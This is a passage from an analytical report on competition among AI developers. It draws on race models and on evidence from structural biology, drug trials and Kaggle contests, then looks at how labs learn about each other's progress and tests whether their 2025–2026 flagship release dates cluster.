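The data fit the prediction. The researchers compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were in a race about 10 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the low-potential ones. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential projects, which typically took 1.8 years. The resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly enough to move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

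The quality gap does not seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about 10 percent. The gap was still about half a standard deviation when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so it is not just that careless scientists choose important proteins.

Hill and Stein also compared other scientists with publicly funded structural-genomics groups, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. They therefore have less reason to race, and they spent longer on important proteins than on minor ones. Using them as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made other scientists finish high-potential projects more than four months sooner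 and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who read that a rival was unlikely planned to take 17 months to finish a project, while those who read that a rival was almost certain planned to take 11. The second group planned only about 3 percent fewer quality checks. More than 8,000 scientists answered a wider version of the survey, and competition shortened the planned time in every field. But fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted for this version replied, and people may not do what they say they would.

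The evidence is consistent on the direction of the effect but not on its size. In the survey, raising the chance of a rival by at least 80 percentage points saved six months. The structural biologists put the chance of a rival at 72 percent for a high-potential project and 57 percent for one with less potential. If the effect is proportional, that difference of 15 points should save only about one month, not four. The larger figure may arise because important projects attract several determined rivals instead of one, or because the comparison with the structural-genomics groups still includes differences unrelated to competition.

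This study measures time from the point when a scientist already has usable crystals and X-ray data. The scientist still has to choose when to reveal a result, as in the researcher's dilemma model, but not when to attempt one. The findings suggest that an AI developer with a working system will spend less time improving it if a rival probably has one too, even if the rival's work is hidden. They do not show whether competition makes developers start risky training runs earlier.

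Two differences affect how far the result applies to AI. Only a few companies can train leading models, so a valuable capability may not attract many more rivals than a minor one. Mistakes may also be cheaper to fix in AI. In structural biology, later deposits closed about three quarters of the quality gap, but most improvements needed a new experiment, and Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. An AI developer can often update a model after release, so it has less reason to wait.

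### What the second team keeps

In March 2013, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of a protein complex. A team at Leiden University deposited almost the same structure a week later, although it had collected its data seven months earlier than the Irvine team. Neither team could see the other's deposit. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Irvine team published in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden team published in a less prominent journal and received 39.

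In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races like this one. In each, the losing team had finished its structure before the winner's became public, so it would probably have been first without the winner. Winning teams were slightly better known on average, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

Losing teams received 21 percent fewer citations than winners, which gave them 44 percent of the two papers' combined total. They were also about 20 percent less likely to publish in a top-ten journal. If citations were the only reward, the runner-up prize r would be 0.79. In the two-player duel, neither player would fire before the chance of hitting reached 81 percent, compared with 41 percent when second place earns nothing. The threshold changes little if the runner-up's share comes out of the winner's.

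Because second place earns so much credit, scientists have less reason to rush than people often assume. They may rush because they overestimate the penalty for being beaten. The 822 structural biologists who answered another of Hill and Stein's surveys expected a beaten paper to receive 59 percent fewer citations. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 percent, compared with an estimate of 3 percent from the database. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a publication of Northwestern University's business school, that scientists think the consequences are "catastrophic when they're probably not".

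In the duel, players act on what they believe second place is worth. A belief that r is 0.41 would lower the threshold from 81 to 57 percent. If AI executives also underestimate what second place is worth, a model based on actual revenue would predict that they wait longer than they do.

But citations to a single paper also leave out part of what a scientist loses by coming second. In the five years after a race, scientists who lost received 20 percent fewer citations for their other work than those who won. The gap was 34 percent for scientists early in their careers. An AI developer that repeatedly comes second could similarly lose investors or staff, even if each product sells well.

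The value of second place also depends on how late it comes. Papers whose structures became public within a month of the winner's received about as many citations as the winning paper, while those eight months behind received about half as many. Teams that publish late may differ in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Still, a single value of r is probably too simple. A developer that expects to match a rival within weeks has much less reason to hurry than one that expects to need a year.

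Scientists who lose a race can also change course. Hill and Stein examined teams that were still working on their structures when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that had already deposited their structures when they lost, and they were more likely to cover several proteins or study how the protein worked. Many also used the winner's structure to help solve their own. Their final citation penalty was 28 percent. In the standard duel, a player who hears that a rival has succeeded can do nothing useful, but an AI developer can copy a method or move to a related problem.

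Reputation makes r harder to measure. When a well-known team competed with a lesser-known one, it received 65 percent of their combined citations if it won and 54 percent if it lost. The lesser-known team received 46 percent if it won and 35 percent if it lost. Dividing the loser's citations by the winner's mixes the reward for speed with the reward for being famous. A better measure divides a team's share when it finishes second by the same team's share when it finishes first. If races attract the same total number of citations whichever team wins, r is about 0.83 for well-known teams and 0.76 for the others. The earlier comparison of spending on Astra and Fable has the same weakness, since OpenAI and Anthropic already had different customers.

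Journals cause most of the citation penalty for publishing second. Among races in which both papers appeared in ranked journals, the citation gap was about 16 percent, but it fell to 4 percent after adjusting for the journal. Leading journals seldom accept a paper once another team has published the result, although *PLoS Biology* has a policy of considering such papers. AI developers don't need an editor's approval to release a system, so their penalty for releasing second depends on customers.

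### When a drug company sees a rival fail

Scientists seldom publish failed attempts, so structural biology shows little about what happens when rivals can see them. Drug companies' failures are much more visible because regulators require the companies to report trial results (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025, *Information disclosure in preemption races*).

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied drug projects between 1997 and 2014 that had reached phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. He measured how often companies ended a project after a rival abandoned one. His comparisons allowed for the usual life cycle of a project and separated rivals working on the same disease from rivals using the same technology.

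| The rival's abandoned project | Effect on the rate at which companies ended their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same technology | Rose by 18 percent |
| Same disease, different technology | No change on average |

When a rival dropped a project that used the same technology, the bad news about that technology influenced companies more than the incentive to continue in a less crowded market. The failure of a different technology made companies less likely to give up only when their project faced few competitors. Companies with drugs in the final stage of trials reacted less to any kind of news, perhaps because they already had good evidence of their own.

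Two projects that share a technology may also fail for the same reason without either company learning from the other. Krieger checked this in several ways, including by focusing on projects less likely to have ended anyway, and concluded that independent failures did not explain his results. By a rough calculation, companies would have spent another 1,683 quarters on phase II trials if they had not learned from each other's failures, which means news of those failures redirected more than $2 billion of research spending.

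Unlike silent duelists, drug companies can see a rival fail and learn from it about their own chances, and the winner does not take everything. The study therefore supports the models in which companies learn from a failure that a shared project is bad. The duel's assumption that each player has a single shot fits drug companies better, since a phase II trial is a large commitment to one drug.

Krieger's study is weaker evidence on the noisy duel, where a public miss lets the surviving players wait. The closest match to such a miss is the failure of a rival pursuing the same disease with a different technology, because the market becomes less crowded and the survivor's technical prospects stay the same. Krieger measured only whether companies ended their projects, so they may have slowed down without it showing in the data.

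The distinction between shared and separate technologies probably applies to AI, where rivals learn much more from a failed training method than from a faulty cluster of chips. But AI developers do not have to publish failed runs, and in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model a firm that discloses fewer failures has an advantage over its rival. Several developers could therefore spend money on the same unworkable method without knowing that others were doing so.

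In Krieger's study, companies also seemed more willing to test risky drugs when more rivals shared their technology. In his model, this happens because a company can learn from a rival's failure and stop before it has spent its whole budget. The silent duel predicts the same pattern without any learning. If AI developers take more risks as rivals enter, researchers would need to know what those developers can learn from one another before counting this as support for the duel.

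### Public scores in prediction contests

Companies and government agencies use Kaggle to run contests in which teams predict, for example, which patients will need hospital care, and the most accurate prediction wins. Teams can enter repeatedly, and a public leaderboard shows each score as it comes in. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) examined 57 contests, which averaged 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000.

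A leaderboard could lead a team that is far behind to quit, or one that is slightly behind to work harder. All 57 contests had leaderboards, so Lemus and Marshall modeled how teams decide whether to continue and used the model to estimate what would have happened without leaderboards. They found that the leaderboard increased the number of entries by 21 percent and the best score by 1.7 percent on average. Most of the extra entries came from the strongest teams.

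The researchers then ran 44 contests for students and randomly chose half to have leaderboards. The leaderboards again increased both the number of entries and the best score, and this test did not depend on the model.

In the larger contests, public rankings helped more when each entry was expensive relative to the prize and when the strongest teams' scores varied widely. A team that cannot see its rivals' scores may stop too early if another attempt is expensive, and variable scores make the lead change more often. Training a leading AI model is expensive and the result is uncertain, so public rankings may also encourage AI developers to keep trying.

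Teams submitted about 20 percent of entries in the last tenth of a contest, compared with 6 percent in the first tenth. More teams were active near the end, although the average time between a team's entries grew. The number of AI releases could likewise rise because more developers are competing, even if none of them is working faster.

These contests differ from the silent duel in almost every way that affects timing. Rivals see each score, and a bad entry does not end a team's chances. The best score at the deadline wins no matter when it was submitted, so the contests are closer to the version of the duel in which distance represents difficulty. They resemble the repeated release of improved AI models more than a single attempt at a breakthrough.

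They also provide little evidence on whether visible progress makes developers reveal their work sooner, because Kaggle posts scores automatically and a team can hide a good solution only by delaying its entry. Lemus and Marshall found no sign that teams timed their entries strategically, but AI developers have no fixed deadline and can earn money as soon as they release a model, whereas Kaggle normally pays only for the final ranking. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) proposes prizes that also depend on what happens during a contest.

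Public scores help rivals judge their position only if the scores are reliable. Kaggle calculates its final ranking from hidden test data that the public scores do not use. The public and final scores were almost perfectly correlated, and in about 79 percent of contests the winner was among the top three on the public leaderboard. AI rankings can be less reliable. A rival that believed the leaderboard score of Meta's special version of Maverick would have overestimated Meta's progress.

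## What AI developers learn about each other before a release

In late 2022, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told employees to speed up work on a competing product, and the company released ChatGPT two weeks later. Four people gave this account to Reuters, whose report appeared in ARY News' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Players in a silent duel never hear anything that could make them hurry, but OpenAI apparently heard about Anthropic's chatbot before Anthropic had announced anything, and sped up in response.

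Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that the company had about 50 people and a working chatbot by the summer of 2022. It held the chatbot back, partly because some employees feared that a release would push other developers to rush out their own. If the Reuters account is right, a rumour about the chatbot had that effect even without a release.

Other accounts suggest that the rumour changed only the launch date. techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), based on interviews with four members of the ChatGPT team, traces the product to a project that OpenAI began in December 2021. Forbes reported in 2023 that ChatGPT had not impressed OpenAI's employees and that the company nearly didn't release it (quoted in Willison, 2025).

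These accounts are compatible if OpenAI had a usable product but little enthusiasm for releasing it until it heard about Anthropic's. In that case, OpenAI would resemble a firm in Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race more than a duelist, because it already had something to show. But Reuters' sources were anonymous and recalled events from more than three years earlier, so the rumour may have mattered less than they remember.

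### Former employees and rumours

People who change employers take their knowledge with them. The seven founders of Anthropic had all worked at OpenAI, and they presumably knew how it trained its models and which ideas had failed. Developers have few other ways to learn so much about each other's failures. But former employees know little about what happens after they leave, and what they know becomes less useful as methods change.

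Some former employees also discuss failures in public, as Yann LeCun did after leaving Meta. But by the time he spoke about Llama 4's test results, rivals had long since decided how to respond to the model.

Current employees pick up rumours, though reports seldom explain where these come from. *OpenAI CEO Warns of ‘Headwinds’ From Resurgent Google* (Palazzolo, 2025) reported that in the autumn of 2025, OpenAI researchers had heard that Google's way of developing a new AI seemed to have overtaken OpenAI's. Altman then warned colleagues in a memo to expect a difficult period. Google launched the model, Gemini 3, in the third week of November.

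Palazzolo dated the memo to October, so OpenAI knew about the model at least two weeks before its launch. Fortune's (2025) date of late November, after the launch, can't be right because Palazzolo had already quoted from the memo on 20 November.

The rumour also seems to have included some technical detail. According to The Decoder, Altman praised Google's work on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, in the memo. OpenAI therefore probably knew that the new model existed and roughly what had made it strong.

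### Leaked documents

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them, because its publishing software made files public unless someone changed a setting. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the files included a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos.

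Anyone who read the draft could learn that Anthropic had finished training Mythos and that it scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The draft also described Anthropic's plan to release the model first to a small group of organisations, so that they could strengthen their software against AI-assisted attacks. The model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

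The leak was unusually reliable because Anthropic had written the document and confirmed to Fortune that it was testing the model. Fortune's report contained no scores, though, so a rival with only that information would have known it was behind but not by how much.

Days later, Anthropic also leaked the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). Source code shows how a product works, so it is probably more useful for copying the tool than for predicting the next model.

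Internal memos also leak. The Decoder reported that after Gemini 3 came out, Altman told staff that OpenAI could release a new reasoning model as early as the following week, and that the model had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. The Information learned of a Meta memo about Avocado, an unreleased model that Meta considered its most capable to date.

Executives write memos partly to encourage their staff, so claims in them about a model's quality deserve some suspicion. Altman had an obvious reason to tell worried employees that OpenAI was about to overtake Google. Launch dates are probably more trustworthy, since staff need them to plan their work and will soon find out if they are wrong.

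### Unreleased models in public tests

Developers sometimes let the public try an unreleased model without revealing its name. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard where Meta entered its special version of Maverick, allows this under a policy that Willison (2024) quotes. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

Rivals can look for these models too. In December 2025, TestingCatalog's *Google tests Gemini 3 Flash model on LM Arena* identified unreleased Google models on the site and described them as a sign that a launch was near. OpenAI's image-generation upgrades had also appeared there. Such a test shows that a system works well enough to try on the public, but the developer may never release it.

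*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Meta and a few other developers could test many versions and publish only the best score. If 27 equally good variants received scores that differed only by chance, the highest would be about two standard deviations too high on average, so a rival that saw only that score would overestimate the model.

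The withdrawn scores were hidden misses, but outsiders could still detect the tests. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops its own AI models. Between January and March 2025, they collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site, along with the models' answers about their own identity. A patient rival could use the same method to count another developer's test models before a launch, but it would not know which ones the developer considered failures.

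### Bets on release dates

People bet on the release dates of AI models on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. If a contract costs 70 cents and pays $1 if a model comes out by a certain date, bettors collectively put the chance at about 70 percent. Employees who know the real date can profit by betting, and their bets may move the price enough for a rival to notice.

In December 2025, four Polymarket accounts made more than $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Information reported suspicions that the bettors had inside information. But Altman's leaked memo had already pointed to a release around then, so a careful reader of the news could have made the same bet. People also noticed these accounts because they won, and others may have lost money on similar guesses.

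There is better evidence that some employees bet on what they know. OpenAI fired one for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to Gizmodo, citing Wired. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and OpenAI's video generator, Sora. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, announced charges against a Google engineer who allegedly used confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, though that case concerned data on search trends.

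Bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week, according to Drew in *When Will We Reach AGI*. But Struct recorded only 60 traders and a volume of about $16,000 in a market on whether OpenAI would release its next leading model on 21 December 2025. In such a small market, one confident bettor can move the price, informed or not. Even accurate odds show only when a model will arrive, not how good it will be.

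### Chips, banks and customers

Training a leading model takes so many chips that a developer can hardly keep all its purchases secret. Google rents servers to both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Palazzolo noted, so it presumably knows how much of its own capacity they use. The Information has also reported that Anthropic held talks with Samsung about manufacturing a custom chip.

Deals for chips and data centres can show how ambitious a developer's future projects might be, sometimes long before they start. But the deals are a poor guide to any particular model, because a developer can use the same chips to train a model or to serve customers, and failed training runs use chips too. There seems to be no public case of a developer working out a rival's release date from its chips or data centres.

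Banks and other advisers may know the plans of two rivals at once. When OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, executives at each company pressed their advisers for information about the other, ARY News reported. Some banks put barriers between the teams working for the two companies in response.

The outcome suggests that this channel was not very reliable. As recently as May, many advisers close to both companies had expected OpenAI to take the first steps towards a share sale, but Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later. However, Anthropic may have changed its plans late.

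A developer that sells a rival's models can see some of that rival's sales. Anthropic shares part of its revenue with Google and Amazon, which sell its models through their cloud services. Google can therefore learn something about what Anthropic's existing models earn, which may help it estimate what it would gain by matching them. But it learns little from this about Anthropic's next model.

Customers who test a model early have more direct knowledge of how well it works. Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo tried Claude for months before Anthropic formally introduced it in March 2023. In 2026, Anthropic planned to show unreleased capabilities to the heads of European companies at a private retreat, according to the files that Nolan described. Many businesses buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and could tell each company what they learn about the other. Confidentiality agreements presumably limit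 this, and there is no good record of how often it happens.

### Published research and shared warnings

Rivals used to learn much more from research papers than they do now. Brodsky's *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'* dates OpenAI's move away from open research to early 2019. Outsiders gradually lost access to its datasets, and details of its training methods became harder to find. A paper that describes a method can be very reliable, because other researchers can try to reproduce the result. But it usually appears after the work has succeeded, and rivals can learn little from it about when the next model will come out.

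Developers also exchange some information directly. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect Chinese competitors that were using the outputs of American models to train their own. This cooperation does not require the companies to tell each other about their unreleased models.

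### Failures and models that stay inside

The public knows about some failed or disappointing training runs only because people talked to journalists. The Decoder, relaying a report by The Information, wrote that while OpenAI was developing GPT-5, improvements that worked on smaller models stopped working on larger ones. It also reported that OpenAI was developing another model, code-named Shallotpeat, to fix faults in its pre-training. The Decoder published this account after OpenAI had released GPT-5.

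Even a rival that hears about a failure may draw the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's difficulties could have meant that pre-training had reached its limits for everyone, and that other developers should also move their money elsewhere. Google's success with Gemini 3 suggests that the problems were mostly specific to OpenAI. The drug companies in Krieger's study could at least see which disease and technology a failed project involved. An AI developer that hears a rumour about a bad training run may not know whether the method, the data or the equipment caused the failure.

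Successful systems can remain hidden too. Anthropic had its chatbot for months before ChatGPT came out, and few people outside the industry had heard of it. Anthropic had also finished training Mythos before the leak. A rival that looked only at products on the market would have underestimated the company both times.

Rivals know even less about how other developers test their systems. Shortly before Anthropic's share sale, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he did not know whether Anthropic's AI development was safe (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). As a competitor, he had a reason to raise doubts, so his remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew.

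### What took developers by surprise

ChatGPT caught Google unprepared, according to Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025), even though many people considered Google the world leader in AI research. But OpenAI's employees had not expected much from ChatGPT either. Demand for ChatGPT may have surprised Google more than the technology did, and no leak from OpenAI could have revealed that demand.

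A developer can know that a rival has a strong model without knowing how customers will respond to it. OpenAI had some warning of Gemini 3 but still treated its success as an emergency. After the launch, OpenAI began an effort it called "Code Red" and sped up its next release. Gemini's monthly users had already risen from 450 million in July 2025 to 650 million in October.

### Why the duel is neither silent nor noisy

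The channels reveal much more about progress than about failure.

| Channel | Signs of progress | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees | Methods in use when they left | Ideas that had not worked by then |
| Rumours and leaked documents | A project's existence, test results and launch plans | Occasional setbacks, often reported late |
| Anonymous public tests | A working system and a possible launch | Very little, if the developer can withdraw its scores |
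| Prediction markets | A likely launch date | A possible delay |
| Chips and data centres | The capacity for larger projects | Almost nothing |
| Advisers, partners and customers | Business plans, sales and early impressions | Disappointing trials, if customers talk |
| Published research | Methods that worked | Almost nothing |

AI developers rarely hear about a rival's failure when it happens, so in this respect their situation is closer to a silent duel than a noisy one. Even if they heard about a quarter of their rivals' failures immediately, the earliest shot in Teraoka's two-player model would come at a hit chance of 38 percent. That is much closer to the silent duel's 33 percent than to the noisy duel's 50 percent.

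Because successes leak more often than failures, a developer that hears nothing about a rival's attempt should think it less likely that the attempt succeeded. Suppose a rival has just finished an attempt that had an even chance of success. If six in ten successes leak before the reveal but only one in ten failures do, a developer that hears nothing should lower its estimate of the chance that the attempt succeeded from 50 to 31 percent. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Published cases leave out failures that stayed secret and rumours that rivals heard but journalists did not.

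The warnings also tend to come late. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after it heard about Anthropic's chatbot, and could do so only because it already had a product. OpenAI heard the rumour about Gemini 3 weeks before the launch, which may be enough time to finish and release a model but not to plan and train a new one. The silent duel could therefore still describe how developers choose their attempts, while the patent race with partly visible progress better predicts when they reveal the results.

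## Release dates of AI models, 2025 to 2026

In the silent duel, each player chooses independently, so one developer's launch should not make another's more likely. If developers hear about each other's plans and react, their launches should cluster. Public release dates can be used to test this for reveals only, because they record when customers received a model, not when the developer committed to training it.

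### Thirty flagship releases

The list below contains flagships, the most capable models their developers had offered to the public or to paying customers in general at the time. It leaves out smaller and cheaper models and new variants of models already on sale. If a developer first gave a model to a few customers, the list gives the date of the wider release, unless that was due within days, in which case it gives the earlier date.

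Most dates come from the developers' own pages: OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and *Model Release Notes* (2026), Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Google's Gemini update page (2026), and SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026). SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, calls itself SpaceXSI in its documentation. The November 2026 dates for Google and OpenAI come from Releasebot's copies of their notes, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) and *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

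This section uses other sources for three developers. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) and Fortune (2026) reported Meta's two launches. SpaceXAI's notes omit Grok 4.3, but Times of AI quotes the company's post announcing it. Anthropic's notes omit Fable 5.2, but the company announced it on 9 November, and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, presents it as the current model.

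Four entries are borderline. Sonnet is in the middle of Anthropic's range, but Anthropic called Sonnet 4.5 the best model in the world for coding. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model, but it was the first GPT-5.3 model, and OpenAI said it combined coding with general reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash belongs to a cheaper line, but Google described it as its most intelligent model for sustained coding and agent work. Grok 4.1 Fast is the only version of Grok 4.1 in SpaceXAI's notes.

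| Date | Developer | Model | Days to nearest rival release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 53 |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 |
| 13 Nov 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 5 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 |
| 19 Nov 2025 | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 17 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
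| 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 |
| 10 Mar 2026 | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.20 | 5 |
| 8 Apr 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | 8 |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 |
| 24 Apr 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 8 |
| 5 May 2026 | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.3 | 11 |
| 19 May 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 |
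| 9 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 21 |
| 8 Jul 2026 | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 1 |
| 9 Jul 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 0 |
| 9 Jul 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 0 |
| 12 Aug 2026 | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 20 |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 |
| 3 Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 2 |
| 21 Sep 2026 | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 18 |
| 13 Oct 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 22 |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 |
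| 10 Nov 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 |
| 17 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 7 |

The number of close pairs depends slightly on the list's starting date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, so a list that began that week would contain one more pair.

### How often launches coincide

Some launches will be close together by chance. If a developer's rivals release models at random at an average rate of λ per day, the probability that at least one of their releases falls within k days of a given date, before or after, is

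1 − exp(−(2k + 1)λ).

With one rival release every 20 days, λ is 0.05 per day. The chance of a rival release on the same day or the day before or after is then 14 percent, and the chance of one within three days is 30 percent.

OpenAI's rivals released 21 flagship models in the 481 days from 7 August 2025 to 30 November 2026, or one every 23 days, so each of OpenAI's nine launches had a 12 percent chance of falling within a day of a rival's. Repeating this calculation for all five developers and adding up the results gives the expected number of close launches.

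| Distance from a rival's release | Releases, out of 30 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Within one day | 9 | 4.0 |
| Within three days | 11 | 8.5 |
| Within seven days | 16 | 15.3 |

Developers were therefore about as likely to launch in the same week as if they had chosen their dates independently, but more than twice as likely to launch within a day of each other.

Part of the difference comes from the days of the week on which developers launch. None of the 30 launches was on a weekend, and 21 were on a Tuesday or a Thursday. OpenAI launched seven of its nine flagships on a Thursday. If each launch keeps its weekday but falls in a random week, the expected number within one day rises from 4.0 to 4.9.

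Nine is still well above 4.9, but the nine launches are not separate pieces of evidence, because each coincidence involves at least two of them. They form six pairs of rival launches within a day of each other, compared with about 2.7 expected by chance. If developers chose their launch dates independently, six or more such pairs would occur about 6 percent of the time. This is suggestive but weak evidence against independence.

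The result does not depend heavily on which models count as flagships. Adding 17 smaller or cheaper models from the same notes, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, brings the total to 47 releases. Of these, 20 came within a day of a rival's release, compared with about 12 expected by chance after allowing for weekdays. Chance would produce at least that many about 7 percent of the time.

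The number of launches within a day of a rival's also depends on how a release date is defined. GPT-5.6 first appeared in a limited release two months after GPT-5.5, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. Chatly's *A Silent Drop From xAI* (2026) reported that a test version of Grok 4.3 appeared on 17 April, the day after Opus 4.7, for subscribers paying $300 a month. Using these earlier dates would raise the count from nine to ten.

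### Gemini 3 and what followed

The best-documented reaction to a rival's launch followed Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) wrote that Gemini 3 set off a flurry of announcements, and named the other two models as the ones that followed. The one-day and three-day counts do not capture this reaction.

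There is evidence that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in reaction to Gemini 3. 9to5Mac describes the model as the product of OpenAI's "Code Red" effort. It came 23 days after Gemini 3 and 28 days after GPT-5.1, while OpenAI's average gap between flagships in this period was 58 days. But OpenAI left the same 28-day gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 the following spring, when there was no known emergency.

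The evidence that Opus 4.5 was a response to Google's release is much weaker. It came out six days later, which is far too short a time to train a model, so Anthropic could at most have changed the launch date. Opus 4.5 also came 56 days after Sonnet 4.5, close to Anthropic's average gap of 58 days, so it would have been due at about that time even if Google had released nothing.

Models are released so often that a rival's launch is rarely more than three weeks away, so release dates alone can't distinguish a reaction that takes three weeks from a coincidence. The narrow windows can only detect developers that change the release date of a finished model.

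### Minutes apart on 5 February 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex minutes apart. *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), a digest by the law firm Cravath, described the launches as part of a contest to win over software developers.

Both companies must have finished their models well before that morning. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Anthropic's previous flagship and GPT-5.3-Codex came out 56 days after OpenAI's, so neither release was early for its developer. If both companies were already going to launch within the same two weeks and each picked a working day at random, they had a one in ten chance of picking the same day.

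Two launches within minutes of each other are harder to explain by chance, although companies often announce products at similar times in the morning. One company may have learned the other's schedule and moved its own launch. Neither company's release notes give a time of day or mention a change of plan, so they don't show whether this happened.

OpenAI did not offer GPT-5.3-Codex through its API, the service that lets other companies build the model into their software, until 24 February, 19 days after launch. The delay could mean that OpenAI brought the launch forward before everything was ready, or that it had always planned to start with its own products.

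### The crowded weeks of July and September

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. The next day, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. OpenAI had already announced GPT-5.6, so the other two companies knew it was coming, though perhaps not on which day.

A developer with a weaker model has a reason to release it before a stronger rival arrives, while it can still attract attention. That might explain the timing of Grok 4.5, but SpaceXAI also had other reasons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that Grok 4.5 was the company's first release since it had gone public and bought Cursor, a start-up that makes AI coding tools. SpaceXAI had trained the model alongside Cursor and promoted it as a coding tool.

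Meta gained little from sharing the day with OpenAI. According to Fortune, Meta compared Muse Spark 1.1 with older OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not with their latest ones. The model ranked behind GPT-5.6 on one coding leaderboard. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emphasised its low cost. The date was a bad choice if Meta picked it with OpenAI in mind, so coincidence seems more likely.

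Early September was even busier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) also lists Meta among the companies that released major models that week. The table omits Meta's model because no exact date was available, and Gemini 3.8 Flash because Google presented it only as its best Flash model.

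OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations on the first day and promised it to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users over the following days. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Astra was OpenAI's first model with what it calls critical cybersecurity capability, which is a good reason to start with a small group. A company that wanted to answer Fable 5.1 quickly might also announce a model before it could serve everyone, but Astra came 56 days after GPT-5.6, which fits OpenAI's usual schedule.

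### Anthropic's response to Astra

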